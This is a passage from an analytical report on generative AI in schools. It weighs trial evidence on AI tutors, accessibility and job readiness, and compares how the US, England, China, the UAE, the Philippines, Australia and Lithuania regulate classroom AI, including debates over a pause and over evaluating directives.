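The Khanmigo trial is direct evidence of a small benefit for pupils who are behind in mathematics. About a quarter of the pupils had a special education designation, and about a tenth had dyslexia. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in the effect between the groups of pupils they compared, but the trial could have detected only large differences. It also tested a mathematics programme and didn't test whether AI can remove a barrier that a disability creates.

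In the Arizona study, Goblins appeared to engage some pupils with disabilities and English learners, who are often hard to reach with such software. Barshay reports that Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects this was because pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. But nobody tested the effect of the voice feature separately. The study also wasn't randomised, so the pupils who used Goblins most may have been more motivated.

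None of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues list is described as a trial with disabled students. Their review draws mostly on preprints, so it could have missed work in special education journals. Even so, the case for AI as an aid to disabled students rests largely on studies of older technology. In 2018 Sarah Wood and colleagues pooled studies of software that reads text aloud and found that it improved comprehension by about 0.35 standard deviations among students with reading disabilities. A chatbot that reads aloud equally well should help in the same way. It is less clear whether what only generative AI can do, such as rewriting a chapter in simpler language, helps students understand the original or just gives them less to learn.

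The right test also depends on what the AI is for. To find out whether a pupil has learned fractions, researchers have to test the pupil without it. But a blind pupil who uses AI to describe diagrams will still need the descriptions, so a fair test would let her keep the tool and check whether its descriptions are correct. Such tests would be fairly cheap, and a ministry could require suppliers to run them with disabled students before selling a tool.

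### Readiness for work

The claim that using AI at school helps people find work later is a forecast, because no one has yet had time to follow pupils from AI lessons into established careers. A pupil who was 15 when ChatGPT appeared is now about 19. Schools can teach pupils about AI. In Nigeria, six weeks of sessions raised scores on multiple-choice questions about AI by 0.31 standard deviations, more than they raised English scores, but the test didn't measure whether pupils would find work.

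The closest supporting evidence comes from computer science education, which the American grant priority also funds. In 2024 Jing Liu and colleagues studied Maryland high schools that had introduced computer science courses at different times. Students with access to a course were more likely to have a job later and earned more early in their careers. But those students learned to program, which is different from using a chatbot in history lessons, and they entered the job market before AI wrote as much code as it does now.

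Higher pay among workers who use AI wouldn't show that teaching pupils to use it raises their later earnings. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that German workers who used computers earned more than others, but so did those who used pencils. Almost anyone could use a pencil, so the higher pay probably reflected the kind of people and jobs involved. Ministries could get better evidence by introducing AI courses in randomly chosen schools first and linking the pupils' records to later earnings.

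AI tools also change quickly. The Nigerian pupils practised on a model that is now badly out of date, and a pupil who starts secondary school this year may not look for a job until the mid-2030s. Knowing how to check a claim, or knowing enough chemistry to spot a wrong answer, will probably be useful for longer than knowing how to phrase a prompt. If so, preparing pupils for work with AI depends largely on teaching ordinary subjects well.

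### National competitiveness

The U.S. Department of Education wants "an AI-ready workforce and the next generation of American AI innovators". This is a political aim more than a measurable effect of classroom AI. Competitiveness is relative, so if every country's workers became 2% more productive, no country would gain on the others, even though all would be richer. The aim can still be reasonable, because a country that taught AI worse than its rivals could fall behind. But giving pupils chatbots is unlikely to create much of a lead, because other countries can buy the same ones.

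The economic case also depends on whether pupils learn more. In 2012 Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann reported that countries with test scores 1 standard deviation (SD) higher had grown about 2 percentage points faster a year. If that relationship were causal, a lasting gain of 0.07 SD, about what Khanmigo pupils gained in a year, would add roughly 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. The full effect would take some 40 years, because higher-scoring pupils would first have to replace everyone now at work. A loss of the same size would reduce growth by the same amount.

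## How governments weigh the concerns against the benefits

A government that expects generative AI to help some pupils and harm others must decide which safeguards to require and who has to show that a tool is safe. Most ministries publish only the result of that decision. The U.S. Department of Education published more of its reasoning in the notice for its April 2026 grant priority, where it responds to each group of public comments and lists what changed.

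### What 300 comments changed

More than 300 people and organisations commented on the draft priority of July 2025.

| What commenters wanted | The department's reply | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition that AI can make programmes more efficient | Agreed | New item: using AI "to improve program outcomes" |
| Age-appropriate rules and national standards | Agreed on the aim, but families and those closest to students should judge what is suitable | "Age-appropriate" added to one item, and a new item on training teachers |
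| Ethical design, bias testing and documentation | Agreed on ethics, but existing law and guidance cover much of this | "And ethical" added |
| Accessible and inclusive tools | Agreed | New item on universal design for learning |
| A broader definition of AI literacy | Partly agreed | Ethical reasoning, critical social inquiry, problem-solving and creativity added |
| A clearer definition of AI | The definition in federal law is best | That definition quoted in a footnote |
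| No AI in classrooms, or basic skills first | The department does not itself give students AI, and young people need to learn to use it | None |
| Proof that tools work, local pilots and an evaluation framework | Will consider evidence requirements for each competition | None |
| Privacy safeguards and parental consent | States and districts should decide | None |
| Cybersecurity standards and training | Agreed that schools need strong security | None |
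| Less screen time and more human contact | Families and educators should decide | None |
| Money for rural schools and technical help | Will consider in future competitions | None |
| Definitions of other terms, including "generative AI" | More definitions would limit flexibility | None |

The department describes the support for each request only with words such as "many" and "some", so the notice doesn't show whether the department followed the majority.

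The successful requests mostly gave applicants another way to qualify for money. The final priority lists 22 kinds of project, and an application needs to include only one, so applicants can ignore the new items on universal design and teacher training. Requests to impose duties on grant holders or vendors, such as obtaining parental consent or testing for bias, failed.

The words "age-appropriate" and "ethical" limit items already in the draft, but the department defines neither term. A district that wanted to teach six-year-olds about AI could argue that its lessons were age-appropriate.

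Building evidence was already an optional kind of project, so a grant can pay for a study of an AI tutor, but a project that only buys the tutor does not have to study its effects. The Secretary may use any part of the priority by itself, so a future competition could require evidence from every applicant.

The refusal to define generative AI also means that tools raising quite different concerns fall under the same definition. The legal definition of AI covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which includes both a program that predicts absences and a chatbot that writes essays.

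### Whose costs the department counted

The notice includes a formal analysis of costs and benefits, but it is about applying for grants. The department finds that the priority imposes little or no cost, because applying is voluntary, an application should take no more work than before, and grant money pays for the project. It finds that the benefits outweigh any costs because the priority will produce "higher quality grant application submissions".

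The department's calculation leaves out effects on learners, such as the harm a bad AI tutor might do or the gains from a good one. The technical reason is that no money is spent under the priority until a competition uses it. But the department also left the question of evidence to those competitions, so it made the general decision to promote AI without estimating the effect on learners.

Even a rough estimate would have been useful. Suppose ten projects of equal size each introduce an AI tutor. If all ten matched the gain from Khan Academy with Khanmigo in Tennessee, the average gain would be about 0.07 SD. If one instead did as badly as the study assistant in Maryland, where grades fell by 0.37 SD, the average gain would drop to about 0.03 SD. If two did, the average would be a small loss. The two trials involved students of different ages and measured different things, so this is not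 a forecast, but it suggests that finding and stopping failures matters at least as much as funding more projects.

### The department's defence

The department tells opponents that finalising the priority does not directly provide students with AI. This is literally true, but one of the 22 items is to "integrate AI-driven tools into classrooms", and a grant can pay for that. A funder has some responsibility for the tool, though less than the school that chooses it.

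Its other defence is that families, states and districts are better placed to judge. This is persuasive for decisions that depend on local knowledge, such as how much screen time a class already has, but much less so for judging whether a product works. The Tennessee trial of a guarded tutor needed more than 6,000 pupils to find a marginal effect, and few districts could run one that large. If each district has to judge alone, many will rely on what the vendor tells them.

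Families also need a way to act on their judgment. The department points to its July 2025 guidance, which recommends that parents understand how AI systems work and take a meaningful part in decisions to adopt them. But the department declined to require schools to notify parents or let them opt out, so a parent who objects may be unable to refuse.

### Five other approaches

Other governments divide the burden of proof differently.

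| Approach | Main concerns | Who has to show what | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits (China, UAE) | Overdependence and young children's safety | The ministry presumes a risk, and no supplier can overcome it by proving its tool safe | Schools, through their ordinary discipline in the UAE |
| Risk classes and a registry (Philippines) | Privacy and unfair decisions | A school that wants to use a tool must assess it first | Binding order |
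| Product standards (England) | Safety, privacy and overdependence | The supplier must show that its product complies | Mainly schools' buying decisions |
| Shared principles and yearly review (Australia) | Nearly all, in general terms | School systems and leaders judge whether a use fits | Each school system's own rules |
| Voluntary local rules (Lithuania) | Whichever the school chooses | Anyone who wants a rule must persuade the school | Whatever the school decides |

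### Limits by age

China's guide sets different limits for each stage of school. Primary pupils may not use open-ended generation on their own, though a teacher can use it with them in class. Lower secondary pupils may explore it in moderation, for example by analysing the logic of an answer. Upper secondary pupils may use it in inquiry projects that also cover how the technology works. The UAE bans generative AI in school for pupils under 13.

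Age limits are easy to understand, and a ministry can set them without testing any products. The research on calculators also gives some support to limits for younger children.

The best evidence of harm from chatbots concerns older pupils. The Turkish pupils who learned less with a plain chatbot were in high school, so a ban for under-13s like the UAE's would not have protected them. In the American data on mathematics homework, ten- and eleven-year-olds spent as long on word problems as before. Thirteen is also the age limit in American children's privacy law and the minimum age set by many chatbot companies. The UAE's limit may therefore be based more on data rules than on research on learning.

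An age limit is also awkward in a classroom because classmates reach it at different times. If the pupils in a class turn 13 at an even rate over the school year, only about half of them will be allowed to use the tool by the middle of the year. China avoids this problem by setting limits by school stage, but what a pupil is allowed to do then changes over a single summer.

### Risk classes and approved tools

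The Philippine order regulates AI according to how schools use it. It bans some uses, including facial recognition, requires strict human oversight of others, such as grading and admissions, and leaves accessibility features to ordinary IT controls. This sensibly applies the strictest rules where a mistake could do the most damage, since a wrong decision about a scholarship matters more than a badly worded video caption.

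A general-purpose chatbot does not belong to one class, because a teacher can use it both to write a practice quiz and to grade an exam. A registry that lists the chatbot as an approved tool doesn't show how a teacher is using it, so the school still has to supervise each use.

Approval can also go out of date, because the supplier may replace a product's underlying model a month after a school assesses it. China's whitelist has the same weakness unless education authorities retest the tools after each major change.

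Assessments also take time. The Philippines has roughly 45,000 public schools. If every school assessed five tools and spent ten hours on each one, they would use 2.25 million hours of staff time, much of it on the same few products. The national registry could prevent most of this duplication if schools could reuse one another's assessments and check only what differs locally.

### Principles and local rules

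Australia's principles can fail even if every school follows them. One school could give every pupil a plain chatbot while another allowed only an AI tutor with safeguards, and both could claim to support learning. General principles leave room for school systems to learn from each other, and they go out of date more slowly than a list of products. Reviews are meant to be yearly, but ministers endorsed the first one about 20 months after they published the framework. It focused more on whether the text was still adequate than on whether pupils were safer.

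In Lithuania, a school can write rules that fit its own pupils, and teachers may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. But a school may write no rules at all, and nearly all schools had none when the ministry announced its guidelines. If 900 schools each spent 40 hours on a policy, the total would be 36,000 hours, and small schools would find the time hardest to spare. A ministry could supply a short default policy that applies until a school replaces it, so every school would have a policy and could still write its own.

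### England's product standards

England's standards place the burden of proof on companies. The original 2025 version covered filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. The January 2026 update added four areas, mostly about pupils' development and well-being. The range is wide because even a secure product can do pupils' homework for them.

The Department for Education recognises that some standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, but it holds the supplier that deals with the school responsible for making sure the standards are met. For example, a small company that builds a history tutor on a model from OpenAI can't inspect how the model was trained, so it has to test the model's behaviour and get promises from OpenAI in its contract. This is still better than leaving the job to the school, which has less expertise and usually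 no contract with OpenAI.

The Department for Education worked with firms such as Google and Microsoft on its safety framework, according to its *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. Their involvement probably made the standards more practical, but it also gave large companies some influence over rules their own products must meet. Small suppliers may also find the paperwork much more expensive than large companies do.

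The standards' main weakness is that suppliers can declare their own compliance without an independent check. In evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education technology platforms, argues that documents do not show whether a system works safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of how products behave.

Such audits need to be large, because serious failures may be rare. If a product mishandles one sensitive conversation in 1,000, an auditor who tests 100 such conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. The auditor would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An AI system could generate these cheaply, but people would still have to check that it was imitating pupils realistically.

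The government was slow to accept the case for outside checks. In a debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, it rejected amendments to set clear standards for classroom technology and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certifying generative AI tools, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. By November 2026 it was consulting on a scheme. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reported that the department will run the scheme itself and certify only products that meet safety requirements. The scheme follows a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, that found recurring gaps in compliance.

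Certification will be voluntary at first, but ministers may make it a legal requirement if few companies take part. While it is voluntary, a school won't know whether an uncertified product failed the test or was never submitted. The threat of legislation gives companies a reason to apply, though a supplier with a poor product may prefer to wait.

A safety certificate also doesn't show that a product helps pupils learn. Schools may well treat it as a general mark of quality, so the department should state prominently on the certificate that it covers only safety.

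### England's dispute in autumn 2026

In December 2025 Olivia Bailey, a junior education minister, told Parliament that her department "has published clear guidance" on AI for schools. Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2025), a record of ministerial answers, lists the policy paper and online support materials as part of that guidance.

Nine months later, experts disagreed, telling the House of Commons Education Committee that schools wanted "much clearer rules of the road", according to Jordan's *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). They called the department's guidance "quite laissez-faire" and thought it was too early to tell whether AI would permanently reduce teachers' workload. The programme for the committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026) lists an official from the teachers' union NASUWT and researchers from University College London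 and Oxford among the witnesses on 8 September. Later that month, the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, said that schools "urgently need" a framework, according to Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026).

The department has published a lot, but its most detailed text is about how companies should build products. A head teacher who wants to know whether fifteen-year-olds may use a general-purpose chatbot for history coursework has to combine a policy paper, safeguarding guidance, exam rules and a supplier's terms, and may still have to decide for herself.

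Universities have even less research and guidance to draw on. In *Written evidence* to the same inquiry, Dale and Drummond warn that without good research or detailed guidance, higher education's response could be fragmented and inconsistent.

Official warnings then became stronger. Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of England's exams regulator, compared AI with smartphones in October. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026) reported that he called outsourcing pupils' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential. On 3 November Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education, said that schools wanted to be sure the products they bought were safe. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) added that the government was working on a code of practice and was worried about products that use game-like features to increase screen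 time.

Two weeks later Waugh went further, saying that AI chatbots should not be used in schools. He was answering a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their "potential harm" (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026).

The scope of that headline is unclear. Read literally, it would rule out a teacher planning a lesson with ChatGPT and a pupil using an AI tutor with safeguards. It would also conflict with the department's own work. Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2026) shows that in March the department was still citing its AI tutoring trials and testbeds in an answer about AI's effect on attainment. AI in Education at Oxford University's *Call for Submissions* describes plans for a public consultation on the product standards in autumn 2026, which would make little sense if schools were about to stop using the products.

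Waugh may have meant that pupils should not use general-purpose chatbots, which would fit the standards much better. But a head teacher who saw only the headline could reasonably switch off every AI tool in the school, while another who read the standards could buy a new one. A minister's answer changes neither the standards nor the statutory safeguarding guidance. The department could resolve the confusion by publishing a page that states how pupils and teachers may each use general-purpose chatbots and education products.

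### The case for waiting

The strongest demand for delay in North America came in April 2026. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) asks for a five-year pause on all generative AI products for pupils in schools, from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school. The campaigners list threats to privacy, thinking skills, relationships, mental health and teachers' professional role, among others. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 250 experts and organisations supported the pause in the United States and Canada and wanted a permanent ban on any product that failed safety tests during that time.

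The argument is partly about who should take the risk. Without a pause, pupils use a product before researchers know whether it harms them, and they can't repeat those school years if it does. In the Chinese county study, the estimated losses in entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, so a school that watched for only one term could have missed most of the problem.

Campaigners also doubt that schools could reverse course quickly. Fortune quotes a complaint that banning mobile phones from schools took more than ten years. By the time a ministry has good evidence against a tool, teachers may have built their lessons around it and districts may have signed long contracts.

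A permanent ban on a product that fails is harder to defend, because a supplier could fix the fault in a week. It would make more sense to ban the version that failed and test the next one.

### The costs of waiting

Pupils who would have benefited lose out during a pause. The gains in Sierra Leone, if they hold up, are large enough to matter to a child who has only one chance at school, and a pupil with a disability may need a tool now. A pause, like any school ban, would also leave pupils free to use general-purpose chatbots at home.

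A complete pause could also prevent researchers from getting the evidence that people are waiting for. Companies can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not whether it helps a class learn more about fractions over a year, so a pause would need an exception for classroom trials.

Evidence about a particular model also goes out of date. The model in the Turkish experiment with school pupils was already old by the time a journal published the results. If a five-year pause began in 2026, it would end in 2031, when schools would be considering products that nobody has seen yet. Some findings still apply to newer models, though. Asking pupils to try a problem before they get help has been a good idea with every model so far.

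Suppose a tool will either raise or lower scores by 0.1 SD a year, and the yearly effects add up. A ministry can find out which by running a one-year trial. The table shows the expected effect per pupil over five years.

| Policy | 70% chance that the tool helps | 40% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt it everywhere and never check | +0.20 SD | −0.10 SD |
| Pause for five years with no trial | 0 | 0 |
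| Run a small trial, then adopt it only if it helps | +0.28 SD | +0.16 SD |
| Start in half of schools, then extend or stop | +0.30 SD | +0.15 SD |

Running a trial matters much more than starting quickly in this example. The two policies that include a trial do best whether the ministry is optimistic or pessimistic, with little difference between them. But if schools that start early can't stop, starting in half of them is worth only 0.24 SD in the optimistic case, less than the small trial. The campaigners' worry about phones is therefore a good reason to begin with a small trial and short contracts, but a much weaker reason to pause without trials.

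A calculation based on test scores leaves out harms such as a leak of medical notes or a pupil's attachment to a chatbot. A ministry can't sensibly add these harms to exam results, because they are different kinds of things. It could instead set minimum conditions for privacy and safety, then compare the effects on learning only among tools that meet them.

Brookings' *3 reasons why going slow to go fast is the right approach* proposes limiting pupils' direct use of AI while keeping uses that help adults teach. It gives the example of the Netherlands, where teachers choose a classroom problem and work with researchers and developers on a tool for it. One project tries to identify primary pupils who may struggle with handwriting so they can get help early.

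This is a good compromise for young children, who gain little from chatting with software that they could not get from an adult. But use by adults needs testing too. In the Turkish trial that gave teachers an AI assistant, pupils became less motivated even though they never used it themselves.

### Whether directives have changed practice

No government appears to have published an evaluation showing that its directive changed what teachers or pupils do. Trials test AI tools, and reviews of the directives mostly check whether the text still reads well, so ministries know more about the effects of chatbots than about the effects of their own rules.

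England comes closest to regular monitoring. Asked in December 2025 how the government had assessed AI use in schools, Bailey said that evidence was still emerging and pointed to the department's survey on technology in schools, held every two years, according to Parallel Parliament. The latest report appeared in November 2025, two months before the new standards on pupils' development. If the department keeps to its schedule, the next will appear in late 2027.

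The survey can show whether AI use has changed, but the cause is harder to establish. Suppose the share of pupils who mainly ask chatbots for answers falls from 60% to 50% in the year after a ministry issues rules. If the share also falls from 60% to 54% in similar schools where the rules don't yet apply, the rules account for only about four of the ten percentage points. Better chatbots or worried parents might explain the rest.

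Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) is studying how AI affects students' learning. In May, members of parliament asked which stages of education and outcomes the study covers, when the findings will appear, and how the ministry will use them to revise its strategy. Every ministry with a directive should have to answer that last question, because a study leads to better policy only if someone has decided in advance which results would change the policy.

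Ministries could evaluate directives fairly cheaply. Lithuania could repeat its survey to see whether the share of schools with a policy has risen from 4%. In England, testers could pose as fourteen-year-olds, paste a quadratic equation into products on sale and record how many give the answer immediately. Doing this before and after certification begins would show whether the scheme had changed the products.

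Measuring the effect on pupils is harder because it requires a comparison. A ministry that plans to train schools on new rules could choose at random which schools go first, then give pupils in both groups a short test without AI before the remaining schools start training. Comparing England with Scotland or Wales, which run their own school systems, would work less well for product standards, because a company that improves its AI tutor for English schools will probably sell the same version there too.
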